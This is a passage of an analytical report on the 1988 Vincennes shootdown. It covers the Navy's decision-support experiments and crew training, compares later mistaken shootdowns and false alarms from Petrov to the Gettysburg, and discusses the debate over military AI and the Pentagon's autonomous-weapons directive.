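In the pilot sessions, the four supporting operators varied so much in skill that they affected how well the captains did. To make later comparisons fairer, the researchers gave those four seats to Navy personnel whom they had trained to a set standard. Two of the seats were those of the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator, the men whose reports misled Rogers aboard the Vincennes in 1988. The later San Diego experiments therefore tested how senior officers handle a large amount of mostly sound information, and provided little evidence about how they handle a trusted petty officer who is wrong.

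### What experienced officers got wrong

In the main baseline experiment, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly tested twelve active-duty officers in six pairs, with one officer playing the captain and the other the tactical action officer. Each pair played four scenarios, each lasting about 25 minutes and including 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention. Officers handling the contacts one at a time would have had about two minutes for each, but several needed attention at once. Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds for one aircraft while also fighting gunboats.

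Analysts transcribed everything the teams said and looked for errors that could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. They found an average of 14, with a range from 9 to 22. It is unclear from the wording whether this count covers one scenario, which would mean a serious error about every two minutes, or all four, which would mean three or four per scenario. Three naval experts who ranked the results by number of errors agreed closely.

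The officers took only about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to prepare a defense when an approaching aircraft was close enough to launch a missile. The researchers attributed other errors to a loss of situation awareness, an officer's grasp of what is happening around him. Of these errors, 45% were also omissions, 29% were improper warnings, many of them to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace, and 3% were improper decisions to fire.

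That 3% was two cases, both involving Mirage F-1 fighters. The analysts counted them as errors because one pair had not established the aircraft's identity and the other had not warned and illuminated it first. The aircraft may still have been legitimate targets. So experienced officers under heavy load were much more likely to do too little than to shoot too soon, which is closer to what happened on the Stark than on the Vincennes.

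Some of the smaller errors are more relevant to Flight 655. According to Morrison and colleagues, officers in the baseline tests confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, connected past events with the wrong contact, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. They made these errors in a quiet laboratory, not under fire. This makes it more plausible that ordinary slips of memory can explain the reports of descent in 1988 without the medical officers' theory of scenario fulfillment. But the tests also gave that theory some support, because some officers kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later. Morrison and colleagues don't say how often either kind of error occurred.

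The experiment also can't show how many of the errors came from stress, because Hutchins and her colleagues report no calm version of the same scenarios for comparison. They varied workload and ambiguity but kept every scenario hurried. Their results show that officers make many mistakes when rushed, but not how quickly mistakes increase as time runs out, because the researchers didn't give some teams more time than others to decide about the same aircraft.

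### Matching a pattern or building a story

The researchers based their remedies on naturalistic decision making, a field in which psychologists study experts, such as fire commanders and hospital staff, in their normal jobs. Gary Klein, one of its founders, recalls in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008) that the Navy became interested in the field after the Vincennes shootdown. The Army had been funding it since the mid-1980s.

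In Klein's own model, the recognition-primed decision, an expert who recognizes a situation remembers what goals make sense in it, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and what action worked before. In a simple case, he acts at once. In a harder one, he first imagines how the action would turn out, and if he sees a problem, he modifies the action or moves on to the next most typical one. Under classical decision theory, he should instead list his options, score each one on every relevant dimension, and pick the best. Klein found that experienced people make up to 90% of their decisions without considering any alternative.

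The second model, explanation-based reasoning, comes from research on jurors by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. Jurors turn the evidence into a story about who did what and why, then choose the verdict that best matches it. They find a story more convincing if it covers most of the evidence, is internally consistent, and explains the evidence better than any other story. The Navy's researchers expected officers to reason this way when the facts are incomplete or seem contradictory.

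A study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller suggested that Aegis officers usually rely on recognition. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the analysts examined 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were judgments about what was going on, and the officers reached about 87% of them by matching features to a familiar pattern and 13% by building a story. The other 80 were choices about what to do, and the officers compared several options in only 5% of them. Only 20 of the 80 choices were meant to resolve the situation. The rest were meant to get more information, manage resources or put the ship in a better position.

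These percentages measure how often officers use each method, not how well it works, so a captain who recognizes the wrong pattern still counts as using recognition.

Both models can account for the decision on the Vincennes. An aircraft that leaves a military airfield during a battle, flies toward the ship, ignores the radio and is labeled "F-14" matches the pattern of an attack. An officer who recognizes that pattern also knows the response, which is to warn the aircraft, illuminate it with radar, then fire at a set range. He also expects that an attacker will probably descend, and Rogers heard that this one was descending.

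Explanation-based reasoning fits the force air-warfare officer better. The influences he listed in his testimony, including the gunboats and the intelligence warnings, formed a story of a coordinated attack. Where a fact didn't fit, he could add an assumption, such as that the pilot had switched off his radar. The competing story, that this was an airliner running late, lost its best support when the identification supervisor failed to find the flight in the schedule. But either model is easy to fit to an event whose ending is known, so the shootdown illustrates the two models without testing them.

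In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite evidence that people form a few hypotheses from early information and find it hard to add others, even when new facts contradict the original ones. They also cite an experiment by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath in which trained naval air-defense personnel showed several well-known biases in their normal work, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

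On this view, the crew decided too early that the aircraft was an F-14 and then discounted signs that it wasn't. Under Klein's model, deciding quickly is less to blame, because that is how experts usually succeed. The model focuses on the cues the crew had and the experience they used to interpret them. Carlson's quick, correct judgment aboard the Sides supports this, since he had the right altitude and drew on what he knew of Iranian pilots.

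The two diagnoses differ most clearly on the false reports of descent. If the tactical information coordinator misread a number by accident, Rogers reasoned normally from bad information, and Klein's model describes the event well. If the coordinator made the error because he believed the aircraft was an F-14, bias had already distorted the cues that Rogers was trying to match. The evidence from 1988 is inconclusive, although bias better explains why the coordinator didn't reconsider after his second IFF query.

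The San Diego team did not choose between the two. They built displays to make recognition faster and added one meant to counter bias.

### The prototype display

The team called their prototype a decision support system. It was for the captain and the tactical action officer, and the version they tested with crews had six parts, or modules:

| Module | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected contact's current data in a clearer layout, with the computer's own judgment of threat or non-threat |
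| Track history | A graph of the contact's movement, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Response manager | Required actions, with the earliest and latest range at which each would be useful |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current judgment, and the assumptions behind it |
| Comparison to normal values | Colored squares showing which of the contact's features fit a known threat |
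| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts and recent changes in them |

The track history module dealt most directly with the altitude trend that was missing in 1988. Hutchins and colleagues point out that an officer who had to remember earlier altitudes might also be switching among three or four contacts a minute, each with up to a dozen items of data. The module's graph let him see a contact's path at a glance.

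Whether an aircraft is climbing or descending matters more than its altitude. Hutchins and her colleagues explain that officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 as more of a potential threat, and that altitudes in between are ambiguous. Flight 655 was at about 12,400 feet when Rogers turned the key, so even a correct altitude reading would have left him uncertain. But a line rising steadily from the runway would have been much harder to mistake for an attack. A later version of the prototype also put an arrow beside the altitude to show whether it was rising, steady or falling, which is close to what Admiral Crowe had requested in 1988.

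The response manager showed the decision window by drawing each action as a bar along a scale of distance, with a pointer that moved as the contact approached. Colors showed which actions the crew had already taken. The designers wanted the display to be a reminder, and they worried about giving officers a "checklist mentality". A captain could see from it that he still had time to wait, but he could also feel pressed to act as the pointer neared the end of a bar.

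The basis for assessment module was the one aimed at bias. It listed the facts that supported a judgment, the facts against it, and what an officer would have to assume to accept it. For Flight 655, it would have listed the climb and the absence of fighter radar signals as facts against a threat. To keep calling the aircraft a threat, an officer would have had to accept the stated assumption that an attacking pilot was climbing with his radar off.

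How much this would have helped on the Vincennes depends on where the module got its data. In the laboratory, the prototype received data directly from the computer running the scenario. On the Vincennes, a display using data from the ship's system would have shown the right altitude, but also the "F-14" label an operator had entered. The experiments didn't test what happens when such a display presents an operator's mistake as evidence.

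### Eight teams, with and without the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype on eight expert teams, focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team played two scenarios with their usual displays and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts, little time and a lot of ambiguity.

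During each run, the researchers asked the officers which contacts concerned them most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the teams had taken the right actions in time.

| Measure | Result with the prototype | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early in the scenario | More | Yes |
| Critical contacts identified midway | More | Yes |
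| Critical contacts identified late | About the same | No |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More | Yes |
| Warnings and radar illumination | About the same | No |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer | Yes |
| Share of talk about critical contacts | Slightly higher | No |

The officers had only just learned to use the prototype, but they were looking at it in 66% of the observers' spot checks and rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They spent less of their clarifying talk on basic facts such as speed, altitude and IFF replies, and they seemed to refer to contacts more precisely. Their teams also queried ambiguous orders, such as those with a wrong track number, somewhat more often, but the increase was not statistically significant. On the Vincennes, such a query might have caught the confusion over track 4474 that Rogers later described.

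The prototype's most useful effect for a captain with little time was to help identify critical contacts early, which leaves more time to check them. It made no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the important contacts had become obvious by then.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the prototype would prevent another Vincennes. Morrison and colleagues measured whether teams defended themselves against real threats, but they report no count of harmless aircraft that teams wrongly attacked. A display that only made officers quicker to defend themselves would score well on this measure while making attacks on harmless aircraft more likely. The officers rated the basis for assessment module highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but this was their opinion, and the experiment did not measure such attacks.

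The result for warnings and illumination is also somewhat suspect. The researchers had predicted that officers with better awareness would take these provocative steps later, but they found no difference in how many contacts the teams warned or illuminated. Several experts then argued that these actions were a poor measure, since a confident commander might reasonably hold back. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

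Eight teams is a small sample, and the statistics may make it look larger. For the fall in messages about sensor data, the test value was 2.16, just over the 2.13 needed for significance in a two-sided test with 16 pairs of scores. Each of the eight teams probably supplied two of those pairs. If the researchers had averaged each team's scores into one pair, the value would have had to reach about 2.36. The scoring of defensive actions has a separate problem because it used a version of the Navy's team performance index, and Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, later described getting raters to agree on that index as a major challenge.

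The team didn't have the resources to test the six modules separately, so nobody knows which ones produced the improvement. The officers disliked the comparison module's colored squares and didn't use them as intended, and the designers removed the module from the next version. This fits the theory somewhat poorly, because they had built the module to support pattern matching, which officers were supposed to rely on most.

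### Training the crew

The training researchers started from the idea of a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and of what each team member needs. Cannon-Bowers and Salas cited work by Kleinman and Serfaty suggesting that this understanding is critical under time pressure, because people can no longer stop to ask for things and must anticipate each other's needs. They proposed teaching crew members each other's jobs, giving them practice with specific feedback, and training leaders to explain how they saw the situation. Another idea, stress exposure, was to have people practice under gradually increasing pressure. Much of the earlier research on it came from clinical settings.

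The tactical information coordinator's constant updates on the Vincennes show the risk of giving teammates information before they ask for it. A well-coordinated team can spread a false report as efficiently as a true one, so its members also need the habit of checking each other.

One course that grew out of the program dealt with situations much like that one. In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a lesson in which the student is an officer in a CIC as unidentified aircraft approach. He speaks faster and louder, snaps at the other operators, and is too busy talking to hear from the electronic-warfare supervisor, who has data on the aircraft. The lesson then teaches ways to relax physically, refocus on the task and work better with the team.

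Another method taught teams to review their own performance. In the version Johnston and colleagues describe, observers write down good and bad examples of teamwork during a simulated battle. An instructor replays the scenario and pauses it at important moments so the team can discuss what it knew and what it should have done. The members then go through their own examples of information exchange, communication, mutual support and leadership. In the next round, the captain runs the review.

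McCarthy and colleagues report that several of these methods improved stress management, teamwork and decision skills in experiments. According to Johnston and colleagues, most of the experiments used teams of three or five people, and some used individuals. The summary by McCarthy and colleagues gives no scores or group sizes, so it supports the claim that training helped but not any estimate of how much. Better teamwork ratings also do not directly show better decisions about whether to fire.

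The last experiment was supposed to combine training with the display. Johnston and colleagues planned to give both to eight six-person teams and compare them with eight teams that had neither. The full set of courses would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they cut it to five and a half. Unlike the earlier display studies, this one had students in all six seats, including the identification supervisor's and the tactical information coordinator's, so it could show whether a team catches its own false reports.

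The study could not show clearly whether the training or the display caused any improvement. The trained teams would also spend two days in the study, while the others spent one. Five more teams had used the display without the training in 1998, which gives a partial comparison, but they took part mainly to help the researchers refine the procedure. When Johnston and colleagues described the plan in June 1999, four teams had finished, but there were no results to report.

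### From the laboratory to the fleet

The display was still a prototype near the end of the program. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, tested the second version, which spread across two touch screens and included a map. It missed his targets that users complete 90% of a set of basic tasks and find the system at least "somewhat easy" to use. It met a third target, for user satisfaction, and all the participants said they had enjoyed working with it. These results are a reason for caution about the high ratings in the earlier experiment, since people can like a display they have trouble using.

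Schmorrow wrote that the Navy planned a formal test aboard a ship in 1999. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher built a model and proposed guidelines for a threat display, drawing on a later series of studies of how Navy officers judge aircraft. They were still recommending what the display should contain, which suggests that the fleet did not yet have a settled design.

Training was easier to bring to the ships because it needed no change to the combat system. With budgets and crews shrinking, McCarthy and colleagues were turning the lessons into a course for ordinary computers that sailors could take at school or at sea with less help from instructors. Johnston and colleagues note that a separate Navy program refined the method of team self-review for training and supporting instructors aboard ship.

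## Other firing decisions made in minutes, 1983–2026

On the Vincennes, the computers had the right altitude, but the crew acted on a wrong one. Trusting the machine can also lead to mistaken firings. By 2003, the US Army was training its Patriot air-defense missile crews to trust their systems more, and within two weeks of the start of the Iraq war those crews had killed three American and British airmen. This section compares these and other decisions made in minutes, some of them correct, by whether the machine's information was right and whether people followed it.

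### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot system uses radar, computers and ground-launched missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning from Iraq to its base at Ali Al Salem. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from American witnesses.

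The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began descending toward the airfield. The radar was tracking a real object, but the computer wrongly marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. It appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including a failure to answer IFF queries. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq had.

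The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. The crew had obeyed their rules of engagement, which let them defend themselves against anything that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

IFF had failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some faults of this kind gave the aircrew no warning. The ground crew had tested the encrypted military mode before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but its crew did not have the codes loaded. The board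 counted this as a contributory factor. However, a Mode 1 query would also have failed if the transponder had lost all power.

The crew also had little chance to check with anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the contact as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

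According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on generic threats and included little on how to spot a false alarm. This looks like automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, but here it was official doctrine. The Register (2004) relayed a description of the troops as "inexperienced", but the board called the crew fully trained, and if the board was right, more of the same training would not have saved the Tornado.

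Waiting probably would have saved the Tornado. The board believed that the computer would have reclassified the contact once the aircraft's path changed. Captain Rogers also waited, but he received a false report that Flight 655 was descending. Extra time helps only if better information arrives during it. Waiting is also risky, because a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and some of its own people.

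On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register reported. American investigators found that the Patriot operators had again mistaken a friendly jet for a missile, this time a ballistic one. Two such mistakes within eleven days suggest a problem with the system and the way the Army used it rather than with any one crew.

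### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer wrongly reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov did not believe the warning and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket exhaust to the satellite's sensors.

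In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had detected nothing, although they could not have seen missiles so early in their flight. He also admitted he had been far from certain.

He had only minutes to report, since a missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and only the country's leaders could order retaliation. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the alarm, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence.

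That evidence is also thinner than for the other cases here. The Soviet government kept the incident secret and published no investigation. The story came out in the 1990s, and much of it depends on Petrov's memory of what he was thinking. Like Commander Carlson of the Sides, he explained his reasoning after he knew he had been right.

Petrov's best reason to suspect an error was that five missiles made little sense as an opening attack. The Patriot crew had no such clue, because a single anti-radiation missile flying at a radar is what a real attack would look like. To doubt their own warning, they would have needed to know how loose the computer's criteria were, or how often friendly jets failed to answer IFF, and nobody had trained them in either. Petrov's skepticism rested on knowledge of his system and of his enemy's likely plans, whereas an officer who simply distrusted computers would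 have dismissed a real warning just as readily.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On the morning of 8 January 2020, an air-defense crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenses were on alert for a response. The authorities had not closed the airspace to airliners.

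Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the shootdown to a chain of errors that began before the flight. The missile crew had moved their mobile unit without correctly realigning its radar, so every direction the radar showed was wrong by about 107 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit, climbing away from the airport, but on the operator's display it seemed to be approaching from the southwest.

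The operator judged the aircraft a threat, and a Guard commander later said the operator had taken it for a cruise missile. He tried to report it to his command center, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the permission his orders required, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired again about half a minute later.

The misaligned radar does not fully explain the decision. An error in direction would not have changed the airliner's height or speed, and a steady climb from an airport was as good a sign of an airliner in 2020 as in 1988. The investigators relied on Iran's armed forces for information about what the missile crew did, and Ukraine and Canada rejected their report as inadequate. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but blamed Iranian officials for recklessness and incompetence.

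Requiring the operator to get permission to fire was meant to add a second judgment. Rogers's headquarters could not supply one, because Admiral Less knew only what the Vincennes told him. A working radio link to Tehran's command center would have helped if someone there could identify the airliner independently. Otherwise, the center would have had only the operator's mistaken description to judge.

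### The Gettysburg in December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg belongs to the same class as the Vincennes and also uses Aegis. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, it fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The other missile passed about 100 feet from the second jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

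The crew had good reason to expect missiles. The Truman's group of ships had just struck the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, for the first time. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The returning jets flew into that battle while the ship's equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft was unreliable.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigators on frequent faults in the IFF system, including old replies that stayed on the screen. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been failing. It was down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew had reduced their radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning plane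 had a fault. The CIC watch was changing at about the same time.

The jets therefore appeared as "unknown" contacts, and the Gettysburg's CIC crew took them for the cruise missiles they expected to see. The ship's equipment had failed to identify the jets, whereas in the Tornado case the computer labeled the aircraft a missile.

They did so partly because the people on watch, according to TWZ, did not know that IFF was not working. A contact that gives no friendly reply is suspicious only when IFF works, because friendly jets also seem silent when it is broken. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, along with distractions. Observers on the cruiser also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

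The equipment clearly contributed to the shootdown, even if nothing mechanical broke, but the Navy's public explanations differed on how much it mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only three factors: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, yet describes the IFF malfunction in the same article. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and also affected other ships. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

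The investigators thought the shootdown was avoidable despite the faults. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. The investigators also wrote, with the same caution as Fogarty's report, that "physiological and psychological factors" may have weakened the CIC team's grasp of events.

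The carrier staff's lawyer noticed the first sign of trouble, friendly symbols on a contact that others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt to the firing, did not do so for almost five minutes. Only a very quick order could have saved the second jet from attack, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. But the cruiser was also tracking a third friendly jet, and during those five minutes only the restraint of the cruiser's crew protected it.

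Many of the causes dated back weeks. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the group to two days, and the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. Its crew took no part in planning the strikes and did not properly understand when or how the jets would return, and more time in front of the display would not have made up for that. That night, the captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned strike aircraft to air defense, and called his superiors to voice concern.

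The Navy treated Hodges much more harshly than Rogers. It relieved him of command in January 2025, and the investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against "the totality of information available" to him, whereas the 1988 reviewers had judged Rogers on what he believed. Rogers's decision would look worse by the standard used for Hodges, because the correct altitude was available on consoles around him.

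### Shootdowns in the 2026 war with Iran

At least two incidents in the 2026 war with Iran may eventually belong in this comparison. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses during an Iranian attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter instead. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said that one pilot had launched three missiles. Nobody can classify the mistake without knowing who made it, because a fighter pilot and a ground missile crew have different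 instruments and different chances to look at the target.

On 4 December, another American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. Pitas and Lang (2026) quote the military's preliminary explanation, "incorrect targeting", in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that, on the day the military released this explanation, the Pentagon's spokesman announced that the phrase would replace "friendly fire". The explanation therefore renames the event without revealing what the attacking crew saw or what their instruments showed, so the table below leaves out both incidents.

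### Sorting the cases

| Case | Was the machine's information right? | Did people follow it? | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | No, it reported five launches that had not happened | No | Minutes | 0 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Mostly, but one device linked another aircraft's Mode II reply to the airliner | Not on altitude, but they did believe the false reply | About 3 min 40 s | 290 |
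| Tornado, 2003 | No, it classified a jet as an anti-radiation missile | Yes | About 1 min | 2 |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | No, it classified a jet as a ballistic missile | Yes | Not given | 1 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | No, it showed a real aircraft in the wrong direction after a crew error | Yes, and they added the judgment that it was hostile | Under 1 min | 176 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Incomplete, it showed friendly jets as unknown | No, they decided that the unknown contacts were missiles | Not given | 0 |

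The Vincennes is the main example of people getting wrong what the machine had right, although the false Mode II reply came from equipment. The Patriot crews accepted a machine's error, while Petrov rejected one. A general rule to trust the machine would have helped on the Vincennes but made Petrov's decision worse, and a rule to distrust it would have had the opposite effect in each case.

The answers also depend on whether the machine's information includes its classification of a target or only its measurements. Patriot's radar measured the Tornado's position well enough to hit it, and only the classification was wrong. Aegis in 1988 did not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to. Having a computer do this removes the risk that a tired petty officer will mistake an airliner for an F-14, but adds the risk that a programmer will set criteria loose enough to classify a landing jet as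 a missile. It can also make errors harder to notice, because the operators see the label but not the measurements behind it.

In all the shootdowns in the table, holding fire would have been right. This reflects how the cases were chosen, since all of them involve harmless aircraft.

A list of mistaken shootdowns will always make restraint look wise, because it leaves out ships lost to surprise attacks. When an attack is real, the lesson can be the opposite, as it was for the captain of the Stark.

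### The decisions nobody recorded

The table includes no case in which the machine was right and the crew followed it. Such cases must be by far the most common, since warships and missile batteries track friendly and civil aircraft every day without shooting at them, but they don't lead to inquiries. Fogarty's count of 150 challenges documents a small number of them, and only because an airliner was then shot down.

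Without the ordinary cases, nobody can calculate how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose that a system judges *N* harmless aircraft, wrongly marks a share *e* of them as hostile, and that the crew catches a share *r* of those false alarms. The expected number of mistaken shootdowns is then

*N* × *e* × (1 − *r*).

The table below uses invented numbers for two very different systems:

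| | Careful crew, poor machine | Passive crew, good machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless aircraft (*N*) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share wrongly marked hostile (*e*) | 1% | 0.01% |
| False alarms | 100 | 1 |
| Share the crew catches (*r*) | 99% | 0% |
| Mistaken shootdowns | 1 | 1 |

Both systems produce one shootdown, in which a machine made an error and people failed to stop it. An investigator who studied only that event could not tell which system had produced it. Removing the crew's veto would raise the number of shootdowns from one to 100 in the first system but make no difference in the second. The Tornado inquiry established how one false alarm got past one crew, but not whether Patriot crews usually caught such errors.

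Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times. Dividing the one mistaken shootdown by the number of attacks would not give an error rate, which depends on how many friendly aircraft crews had a chance to mistake for missiles. That number could be far larger.

Successful interventions are even easier to miss than failures. Petrov's became famous because the stakes were enormous and the secret eventually came out. A smaller one may be known only from an anecdote. The Register, for example, quotes a witness who remembered a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Nobody can count such interventions unless crews report them at the time.

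In its first announcement about the Gettysburg, Central Command mentioned only the jet that the cruiser had shot down, Task & Purpose notes. The Navy's investigation later covered the near miss and the third jet, which the crew had tracked without firing. If the first missile had also missed, the public might never have learned about any of the three jets.

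## The case in the debate over military AI

Writers on military robots and AI have drawn opposite lessons from the Vincennes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He thought they could avoid scenario fulfillment, and he gave the shootdown as an example of that error. In P. W. Singer's account in *Wired for War*, published the same year, the crew trusted a computer too much, and nobody challenged Aegis when it showed the airliner as an F-14. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the case as an example of a crew trusting the computer too little.

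The last two accounts contradict each other about what the computer showed, and neither matches the record. An operator entered the "F-14" label by hand, and Aegis never classified the aircraft as a fighter or an airliner.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first set rules for autonomous weapons in November 2012, in Directive 3000.09. A new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

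According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous one can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon also works on its own, but a person watches it and can step in. All of them must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon has never formally defined that phrase. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

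By these definitions, the Vincennes's crew used Aegis as a semi-autonomous weapon, since Rogers chose the target and turned the key himself. A rule requiring a person to decide would have changed nothing on 3 July 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes another requirement that is closer to what went wrong, which is that a weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The Vincennes's displays would be hard to defend under that rule, because the large screen left out altitude and the read-outs did not show whether the altitude was rising.

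On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. One of the memorandum's aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the rules described here are those of 2023.

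The directive covers weapons, but some military AI now in use only advises the people who fire them. CSIS proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. A House version of the defense bill would instead require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends or influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Vincennes is a good argument for covering such software under some rule, because the missiles worked as intended and the errors that mattered were in the information Rogers received before he fired them.

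### Three readings of the shootdown

Arkin treats people as the weak part of the system. A machine feels no fear, and a programmer can keep it from distorting new data to fit an existing belief. Arkin also argued that a robot can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, because it has no life of its own to protect. The record partly supports this view. The ship's altitude data was correct from takeoff to impact, and Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on that data alone.

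But this reading depends on a machine that can identify aircraft, and Aegis was not built to do that, as Crowe pointed out in 1988. Someone would have to write the identification criteria, and loose criteria led a Patriot computer to classify a landing Tornado jet as a missile. A computer that followed the Vincennes's standing orders would also have begun by marking the airliner "assumed enemy". Arkin's point about self-preservation doesn't apply to a cruiser, because a computer defending a ship is also defending its crew.

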